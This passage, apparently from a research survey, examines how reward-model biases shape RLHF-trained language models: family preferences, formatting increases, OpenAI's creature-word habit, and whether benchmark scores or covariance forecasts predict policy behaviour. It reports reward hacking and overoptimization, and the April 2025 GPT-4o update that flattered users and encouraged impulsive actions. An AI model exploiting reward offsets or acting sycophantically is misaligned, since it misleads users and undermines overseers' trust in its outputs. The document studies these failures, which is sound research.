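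Reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d) of word ranks, not of scores, so they can't serve as values of δ. They also describe only one-word answers, and because they compare reward models with each other, they don't show which family is closer to human preferences.

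The same contrast appeared in the language models' word probabilities, both before and after instruction tuning. To test whether reward models inherit it from the language models, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the families narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the gap between Qwen and the other two families remained, and two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the language model's abilities, and it may have preserved its biases too.

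Base models may also affect which writing styles earn a high reward. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of a particular language model, relative to a panel of other models. The absolute rank correlation between this typicality and reward averaged about 0.1, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The own-family premium that Wang and colleagues measured is a related effect.

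### Formatting at successive public checkpoints

Wang and colleagues used published checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B to track when formatting spreads during training. The checkpoints came from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO on preference pairs, and after the final stage, which rewards answers that pass automatic checks and uses no reward model. Each checkpoint answered the same 1,000 prompts, and a script recorded which responses contained formatting.

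During the DPO stage, the share of formatted responses rose by 24 percentage points for Tulu 3, 23 for OLMo 2 and 15 for OLMo 3. It then stayed flat through the final stage in all three series. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 41% of OLMo 3's responses after DPO, but raising the limit to 3,400 tokens changed the measured increases by at most 0.7 points.

The timing of the increase is consistent with an offset in the preference data, because a model can learn to favor formatting from comparisons, while an automatic check of the answer doesn't directly reward formatting. But DPO uses no separate reward model, so the increase doesn't measure any reward model's offset. Some of the added formatting may also have helped readers.

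### Goblins in ChatGPT

In the best-documented case from a deployed chatbot, OpenAI reported in April 2026 that its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, and that setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The chatbot was instructed to use playful language in that setting, which explains part of the difference.

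OpenAI then compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This shows the usual direction of the gap, but OpenAI did not publish its size, so it can't be expressed in standard deviations. The audit also compared natural outputs, so those with creature words may have been more playful in other ways that the reward was meant to encourage.

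Developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the frequency of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For rare words, this means the log-odds shifted by nearly the same amount, almost as if the reward had applied to every prompt. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts.

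The habit could also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Model outputs that contain a rewarded habit can enter the fine-tuning data and make the next model more prone to it, much as an offset accumulates over repeated rounds of RLHF.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction barred mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's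 request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an earlier episode with more serious effects, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

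OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

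A small change in the weight on user feedback can make training increase sycophancy instead of reducing it. Suppose sycophantic responses score 0.3 standard deviations lower than others on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on user feedback. With 30% of the weight on feedback, the combined reward gap is −0.06, and training at β = 0.1 lowers the share of sycophantic responses from 10% to about 6%. With 45% on feedback, the gap is +0.06 and the share rises to 17%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI published neither the weights nor the gaps.

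OpenAI wrote that, before the update's release, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and launched the update. If training on user approval rewards agreement, a test based on user approval is likely to favor it too.

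### Offset size, optimization strength and other changes

We can't tell how large a reward offset was by observing the deployed model. When a feature doesn't affect the spread of scores, policy optimization changes its log-odds by the reward gap divided by β, so the change in behavior gives only that ratio. For example, a 175% rise in a rare word is a shift of about 1.0 in log-odds. That shift could come from a gap of 0.1 standard deviations at β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 at β = 0.5, or a smaller gap that accumulated over several rounds.

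The same ambiguity applies to the public checkpoints. A rise of 24 percentage points requires a log-odds shift of at least 0.98. That minimum applies to a rise from 38% to 62%, and any other starting rate requires a larger shift. Converting the shift into a reward gap again requires knowing the effective strength of optimization, including how far the run stopped short of the optimal policy.

Other changes made at the same time add to the uncertainty. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not report a run that added only the user feedback signal. The rise in mentions of goblins after GPT-5.1 reflects both the new model and any change in how people used it. Developers could separate these causes by repeating a training run with one reward removed, but they have not published most of the rewards, settings and intermediate models needed to do this.

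Better reward model test scores would not be enough to show that correcting a bias worked, either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who corrects one bias in a reward model. The correction may succeed, shift the optimization towards another unwanted feature, or go too far and lower true quality. They prove that all three outcomes can produce identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even if the evaluator knows each response's true reward. The outcomes differ in the responses the optimized policy then writes, which the test set may not contain.

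Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the second outcome by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. Without a length penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Subtracting 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens shortened the responses as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed this decline. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

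## Studies that compare reward model test scores with the trained policies

Developers usually choose a reward model for training by its accuracy on a benchmark. Several groups have checked whether such scores predict how well the trained policy performs. They score multiple reward models on a test, optimize the same policy against each one, and correlate the test scores with some outcome measured on the resulting policies.

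The meaning of a correlation between reward model test scores and policy outcomes depends on which outcome a study measures. Quality is how good the optimized policy's responses are, as judged by people, benchmarks or a gold reward. Regret is how far the policy falls short of what the same procedure would achieve with the gold reward. Policy distortion is the change in features such as length or formatting that quality does not justify. Nearly all of these studies measure quality or regret, and both measures can hide distortion.

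### Accuracy and calibration as predictors of regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured regret. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained from optimizing the proxy by the gold reward gained from optimizing the gold model directly. A ratio of 1 means no regret.

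Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-1,280 and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. (This measure compares rank orders, and 1 means the same order.) Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different regret. These correlations are imprecise because all 90 combinations come from the same ten reward models. A second analysis of PPO without a penalty, in the paper's appendix, gave a correlation of 0.48. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the correlation was 0.67.

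The choice of test pairs affected the correlation. Under best-of-n, the outcome on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. PPO showed no such pattern, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's responses to others. Taking the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently raise the correlation.

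The quality of the paired responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs for PPO compared a high-ranking response with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one. The best-of-n result is surprising because best-of-1,280 depends almost entirely on how the reward model orders the top responses. Random label flips may cause errors at every level of quality, which would make accuracy on middling responses a good guide to accuracy on the top ones. It would be a poor guide for a reward model whose errors occur mainly among the best responses.

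Wen and colleagues also found that going from two to five responses per prompt raised the correlation for accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. The best of the other statistics they tried, a rank correlation called ξ, reached 0.68 and 0.69. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, adding responses per prompt helped under best-of-n but made no significant difference under PPO.

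Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. A reward model is well calibrated if the responses to which it gives a 70% chance of being preferred win 70% of the time. Doubling every score ruins calibration but doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. Calibration also doesn't reveal a bias that raters share, because a reward model that has learned their 55-to-45 preference for lists is perfectly calibrated against them.

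*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found a larger benefit from extra responses. Its benchmark, RewardMATH, compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. RewardMATH also keeps correct and incorrect solutions similar in other respects. If the correct solutions in a test are usually longer, a reward model can score well just by giving longer solutions higher rewards.

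Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, judge benchmark designs by how well their scores track overoptimization. They recommend treating the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the end goal. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score causes no overoptimization but is useless.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

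Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured the quality of trained policies by human vote. Each of nine reward models scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another chosen at random, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes among the nine resulting policies and three unmodified models.

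The main test used 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 language models. Of the metrics computed on these votes, accuracy predicted the trained policies' scores best. The benchmark's correlation with those scores reached 0.77, and giving more weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories raised it to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

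Another metric compared each reward model's ranking of the 20 language models, based on how often it preferred their responses, with the human ranking. This metric's correlation with the outcome of training was close to zero. Frick and colleagues think such rankings are too coarse. The rankings can also change when a reward model gives a bonus to everything one language model writes, although such a bonus cancels in training.

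Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The approximate 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The study also compared many metrics and categories, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. The trained policies were also close in quality. The best and worst were 44 points apart on the Arena's scale, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

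A second test used problems with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. A best-of-k curve shows how often the reward model's top choice among k responses is correct as k grows from 1 to 32. On a coding benchmark, the curves for many reward models turned downward, which is a sign of overoptimization. Summary figures from the curves predicted the human votes less well than accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the curves may matter more for methods that risk overoptimization more than DPO on a fixed set of responses does.

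### The accuracy paradox and reward variance

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with highly accurate ones. They saved reward models at different stages of training and used each to train small T5 language models with PPO on a question-answering dataset. They measured quality separately for relevance, factuality and completeness.

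This is weak evidence against accuracy. The policies were scored by three other reward models with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, barely above the 69%, 77% and 70% reached by the most accurate reward models used for training. The paper also picks out the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length, so a moderately accurate reward model could easily come first by chance.

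Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a firmer reason why accuracy alone is not enough. Policy optimization depends on the distances between scores, which accuracy ignores. Let V be the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the initial policy's responses to one prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Their first theorem states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

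V^(−1/3).

If a reward model's scores are ten times closer together, V is 100 times smaller and this minimum time is 4.6 times longer. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient is very small when the variance is low, then shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy.

A second theorem covers simplified policies that have a separate parameter for each response. Training these policies can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. It can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if that model scores one good response far above all the others. In best-of-n, however, a reward model that ranks everything correctly is always optimal.

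Razin and colleagues put six proxy rewards and the gold reward on a common scale, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against each proxy with RLOO. They measured quality by the gain in gold reward. Five proxies were ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth was the gold reward with the distances between scores compressed. It ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and gold reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained on it.

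After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. They note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

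In the first two passes, training on one ordinary proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Variance therefore predicts early progress better than the final result.

A reward model can also suit one policy and not another, since V depends on which responses the policy generates. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in gold reward.

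### Matching the reward model to the policy

*RewardBench 2* compared best-of-n and PPO on a larger scale, measuring quality on standard benchmarks. In its test, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. For best-of-16, the paper used 113 reward models to select among responses from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B. The test score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

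The results were different with PPO, which the researchers used to train the same policy against 17 reward models. The lowest test scores went with worse policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

Some reward models with top test scores produced poor policies. These reward models had a different starting model from the policy. For example, one built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu policy, although both descend from the same base model. Performance also dropped, but by less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Lowering the KL coefficient did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

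This advice seems to conflict with the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which proxies from the policy's own family and from other families led to similar shares of unbacked reward. However, the share of unbacked reward and the average benchmark score are different outcomes, and a mismatched reward model could slow the policy's progress without being easier to exploit.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

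Some newer reward models write an assessment of two responses before choosing between them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *R-Align* whether checking these written reasons improves predictions. In their opening example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but gives the reply's bulleted list as its reason.

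In one study, Gemini-3-Pro wrote reference reasons for the correct choice in three preference benchmarks, then checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. The study's fidelity score is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on every benchmark. But on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When each judge supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy, reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on standard benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

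Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, the fidelity score correlated with the policy's average benchmark quality at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the preference benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. However, the comparison covers about seven judges, and the collapsed policy strongly influences the result. For the six judges other than RRM-32B, the published averages give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so fidelity still predicts quality better, but by a much smaller margin.

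Checking a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts therefore probably helps predict how the trained policy will perform, and especially whether it will collapse. Rewarding only correct verdicts can make the reasons worse. Such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. Requiring sound reasons as well cut that share to 29% and led to a better policy.

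The method doesn't work on ordinary reward models, which output only a number. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict. The study again measured quality as its outcome, so it doesn't show whether policies trained with low-fidelity judges used more lists.

### Length and style in the outcome

Voters who share the reward model's bias toward length or formatting can mistake the distortion it causes in the trained policies for quality. Evaluators have widely adopted length-controlled comparisons for this reason, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

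Frick and colleagues recalculated their results with such a correction. They added length and Markdown formatting to the Bradley-Terry model of the votes to remove the average effect of these features on voters from each policy's score.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Score after style control |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1201 |
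| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1185 |
| none (starting policy) | 1178 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1170 |

The order barely changed. The best policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32, so style accounts for about a sixth of the original lead. Every trained policy lost more points than the starting policy did, which suggests that training made responses longer or more heavily formatted. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no error estimates for them.

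Style control slightly weakened the correlations between the outcome and the metrics based on human votes, including accuracy, but did not change the correlations between the outcome and the tests of correctness. This would be expected if agreement with human votes predicted the outcome partly because the voters in the test and the later voters like the same styles. Style control covers only length and Markdown, so flattery or a confident tone could still raise both the accuracy and the outcome.

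Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, are unusual in reporting response length as an outcome. When they trained policies with RLOO against 8-billion-parameter reward models designed to be more robust, responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%, so much of the usual length was probably unnecessary. The study compares training methods and does not establish that a reward model's test score predicts response length across many reward models.

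### The tests applied to the running example

None of these studies deliberately introduced an offset and tested whether a test score predicted the resulting distortion. Wen and colleagues came closest to controlling the reward models' errors, but they did so by flipping labels at random, which favors no particular feature. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data, which removes a common source of offsets. Their correlation of 0.75 therefore applies to errors without a consistent direction.

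The table uses the running example to compare a flawless reward model with three faulty ones. The first adds 0.2 standard deviations to the one response in ten that has a certain feature. The second adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The third adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance | EPIC distance | Share of possible quality gain, best-of-16 | Distortion, best-of-16 |
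|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 100% | none |
| Feature bonus | 99.0% | 1.004 | 0.03 | 99.8% | feature rises from 10% to 13.5% |
| Random noise | 93.7% | 1.040 | 0.10 | 98.1% | none |
| Length bonus | 93.7% | 1.040 | 0.10 | 98.1% | length rises by 0.35 standard deviations |

A study that used quality or regret as its outcome would treat the noisy reward model and the one with the length bonus as equally good. Accuracy could predict regret perfectly across such reward models and still give no information about length.

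Reward variance is slightly higher with the bonuses than without them. On prompts where all responses are equally good, all the variance would come from an offset. A developer who looks for high reward variance could therefore end up choosing a reward model because of its offset.

The EPIC distance is one of several measures that compare two reward functions without training a policy. For responses to a single prompt, it equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. Adding a constant to every score or changing the scale doesn't affect it. Wen and colleagues note that EPIC and a later measure called STARC provide upper bounds on regret, but assume access to the gold reward, which developers don't have. In the running example, the EPIC distance from the gold reward is three times as large for the noisy reward model as for the one with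 the feature bonus, although only the bonus distorts the policy.

Style-controlled tests are more useful for finding offsets. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content when the responses vary in style. Researchers can use such a test to measure accuracy separately on pairs in which the better response has the favored style and pairs in which the worse one does. With the feature bonus of 0.2, accuracy on mixed pairs is 100% when the better response has the feature and 88.8% when the worse one does. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the gap between the two kinds of pair is eleven points, and its sign shows whether the reward model favors or penalizes the feature. Random noise lowers accuracy equally on both kinds of pair.

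The Ties questions in *RewardBench 2* also test for arbitrary preferences. Each has several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the margin between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A reward model with a small offset can pass this test. For example, if right answers score one point above wrong ones, a model that adds 0.2 to some right answers still meets both conditions, but training at β = 0.1 would raise the share of those answers from 10% to 45%. Scores on Ties had a relatively low correlation with the best-of-16 results. The researchers point out that none of their seven tasks measures this ability, so the low correlation is no reason to dismiss the test.

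Best-of-k curves reveal an offset only if the feature conflicts with correctness. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, favors long answers. With responses from Llama-3-8B, the accuracy of its choices fell from 45% at the peak of the curve to 32% at k = 32, averaged over five benchmarks. A bonus for a feature that doesn't conflict with correctness, such as bold text, would barely slow the curve's rise.

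Even a style-controlled test covers only the features its designers thought to vary. It also uses responses written or edited for the test instead of responses from the policy. Measuring the covariance between a feature and the reward on the policy's own samples avoids the second problem.

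## Forecasts of policy change from the policy's own samples

A developer can sample responses from the policy they plan to train, score them with the reward model, and compute each feature's covariance with the score among responses to the same prompt. By the covariance theorems, this determines how the feature initially changes. The method requires no training run and is specific to the policy, whereas a benchmark gives the reward model the same score whichever policy the developer plans to train.

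### A worked example

Suppose a policy is already optimal for one reward model and a developer switches to a new one. Let Δr be a response's new score minus its old score. The new optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(Δr/β), up to rescaling. For small changes, the mean of a feature f then moves by

κ · Cov(f, Δr), with κ = 1/β,

where the covariance is taken within each prompt and averaged over prompts. If the policy has had no such training yet, the score itself takes the place of Δr.

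In this example, a policy has four equally likely responses to one prompt. The new reward model adds 0.2 for a list and 0.1 for every hundred words beyond the first hundred.

| Response | List | Words | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 300 | 0.4 |
| B | yes | 200 | 0.3 |
| C | no | 200 | 0.1 |
| D | no | 100 | 0 |

The average Δr is 0.2. Multiplying each response's deviation from the average Δr by its deviation from the average feature value, then averaging the products, gives

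lists: (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2)/4 = 0.075

words: (100 × 0.2 + 0 + 0 + 100 × 0.2)/4 = 10.

At β = 1, the linear forecast is a rise in lists from 50% to 57.5% of responses and in average length from 200 to 210 words. The exact optimum has 57.4% lists and an average of 209.9 words. At β = 0.1, the forecast for lists is 125%, which is impossible, and the exact share is 95%. The forecast direction is right in both cases, but the forecast size is accurate only when the change is small.

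In the running example, the covariance between the feature and the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. With 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the standard error is about 0.0055, so the covariance would be just over three standard errors from zero. If only 1% of responses had the feature, the covariance would be about one standard error from zero with the same sample size, which is too close to establish its sign.

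### The reward-gap sign test

Shapira and colleagues avoided the problem of rare features by instructing a language model to produce both kinds of response. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous one. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

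The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of their size.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this reward gap and ran best-of-n with a different policy. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. The gap might not have predicted this, because it came from another model's instructed responses and because best-of-n depends more on the highest scores than on the mean.

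After PPO training, the same policy was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, even though most prompts had a negative gap. The number of prompts with a positive gap therefore doesn't determine the net change, which also depends on the size of each gap and how often the policy agreed before training.

The instructions may also have changed more than agreement. A response written to support the user may sound more encouraging or assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap could reflect higher rewards for that style. Sampling the policy without such instructions avoids this problem but requires many more samples when agreement is rare.

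### Two predictors and a placebo

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts most thoroughly, in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They used the Qwen policy and proxy from the earlier experiments on unbacked reward and asked how the policy would respond to a change in its reward model.

Two predictors were compared. The covariance predictor is the formula above. The deletion predictor uses each feature's deletion effect, which is the average drop in score when a script removes the feature and keeps every other character. It multiplies the change in each deletion effect by the covariances among the features.

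In the four-response example, deleting the list markup would lower the reward by 0.2. The variance of the list feature is 0.25 and its covariance with length is 25 words, so the forecast based on this reward change is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, more lists and 25 × 0.2 = 5 more words. This is only half of the growth in length, because deleting the markup doesn't measure the separate bonus for words.

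The two predictors agree only if the new reward model adds a separate amount for each measured feature. The actual proxy did not do this. Its score fell by 0.17 standard deviations when a script removed headers and bold text, by 0.03 when the script removed list markers, and by 0.49 when it removed all three.

To edit the proxy in known directions, Wang and colleagues retrained it several times on the same 5,997 pairs, changing only the labels. About half were its original training pairs. Most of the others paired a response with a copy that lacked one of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, or a list of external resources. They trained one model, the placebo, on the original proxy's own preference probabilities, so the reward it gave each feature should have stayed the same. For each edited model, they shifted the log-odds of the labels up or down on the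 pairs for chosen features. Comparing an edited model with the placebo removes the effect of retraining itself.

Eight edited models combined high and low settings of the four features in a balanced design to separate each feature's effect from the others'. On the policies' own responses, the edits changed the reward for headers and bold text by between 0.45 and 0.87 standard deviations, several times the offset in the running example.

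The researchers trained each of six policies for another 200 steps against the placebo and, in separate runs, against each of the eight edited models, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, computed all the forecasts and fixed the analysis plan.

### What the forecasts got right

The explained share is 1 minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared changes. At steps 160 to 200, it was:

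| Feature | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

For each predictor, the researchers fitted one coefficient κ per feature after the runs. The percentages therefore measure how well a predictor captured the relative sizes of the changes across edits and policies, not whether it could have forecast their absolute sizes.

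For the four features that a script can delete, both predictors got the direction right in all 20 cases where the forecast had the same sign for every starting policy. The price predictor did better than the other on headers. It was weak on length, where it also got the direction wrong for two edited models.

These results cover six of the eight edited models. Of the other two, one raised the reward for summaries and the other lowered the reward for headers. Under these two, responses kept getting longer until 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit, and a rule fixed in advance excluded both models from the main analysis. Including them leaves the covariance predictor at 83% but lowers the reward-offset predictor to 15%.

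Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the policies. GRPO divides scores by their spread within a group, so the forecast must divide scores by their within-prompt standard deviation. The covariance predictor predicted the right direction in all 22 cases with a consistent forecast and explained 75% of the response, compared with 55% for the price predictor.

Replacing the proxy with a better reward model was a harder test. The original was trained on 3,000 preference pairs. Two of the three replacements used Qwen as their base model, one with 20,000 training pairs and the other with 80,000. The third used Llama and had 20,000 pairs. This time the researchers kept the κ fitted to the planted edits, so nothing in the forecast came from the new runs. The forecast explained 66% of the response and gave the right direction in all seven cases with a consistent sign. Its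 largest miss was with the Llama model, where the policy added 3.5 times as many headers as forecast. With κ refitted to these runs, the covariance predictor explained 77% of the response and the price predictor 30%.

### How long a forecast lasts

The same calculation can forecast unbacked reward (the proxy reward minus the gold reward) by treating it as another feature of a response, so nobody needs to know which features the policy will exploit. Over steps 20 to 30, this forecast ranked the six planted edits with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, although the forecasts for formatting and length remained accurate.

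The reversal occurred again, from 1.00 to −0.60, when every reward model started with the same spread of scores, and from 0.89 to −0.83 under GRPO. A short trial run would not have given a better forecast, because the actual ranking of the edits reversed between step 25 and step 200.

The three real upgrades kept their order. As forecast, unbacked reward fell and gold reward rose under each of them, for all three policies at both stages. One reason may be that the upgrades had forecast effects several times larger than those of the planted edits. The planted edits changed unbacked reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations in the first 30 steps, so small later effects could easily reorder them.

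Wang and colleagues suggest a different reason. Late in training, unbacked reward was highest for the edits that had moved the policy furthest from its starting point, and the policy moved furthest when an edit lowered the reward for headers. Under those edits, headers fell by two to three times the forecast amount. None of the real upgrades lowered the reward for headers. A follow-up experiment, which tested raising and lowering that reward by equal amounts, supported only part of this explanation. The policy again moved further when the reward was lowered, but gold reward did not fall correspondingly with distance.

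The follow-up showed that the covariance itself changes as the policy changes. The researchers recomputed it on policies trained for 400 steps. After the price cut, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005. They do not know why the sign changed.

They also applied the forecast to 13 corrections from Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments, including the random audits and length penalties. Its ranking of the corrections' effects on unbacked reward had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the actual effects at steps 50 to 150. This is weaker evidence because the outcomes were already known. Correlations for gold reward were only 0.28 to 0.51, so the method was much better at identifying which corrections reduced unbacked reward than which improved quality.

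### Responses that stop short of 1/β

For one feature and idealized updates with step size η, the response to an edit after t steps is

(1 − exp(−ηβt))/β · Cov(f, Δr).

At first the response grows by η · Cov(f, Δr) per step, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty then slows the growth until the response levels off at Cov(f, Δr)/β. Halving β should therefore double both the final response and the time to reach it.

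Wang and colleagues tested this with a reward model that increased the reward for headers, bold text and list markers, using three KL coefficients and 400 steps. The table gives averages over three policies, relative to the placebo.

| β | Final rise, in formatting elements per response | Time constant, in steps | Initial rise per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
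| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

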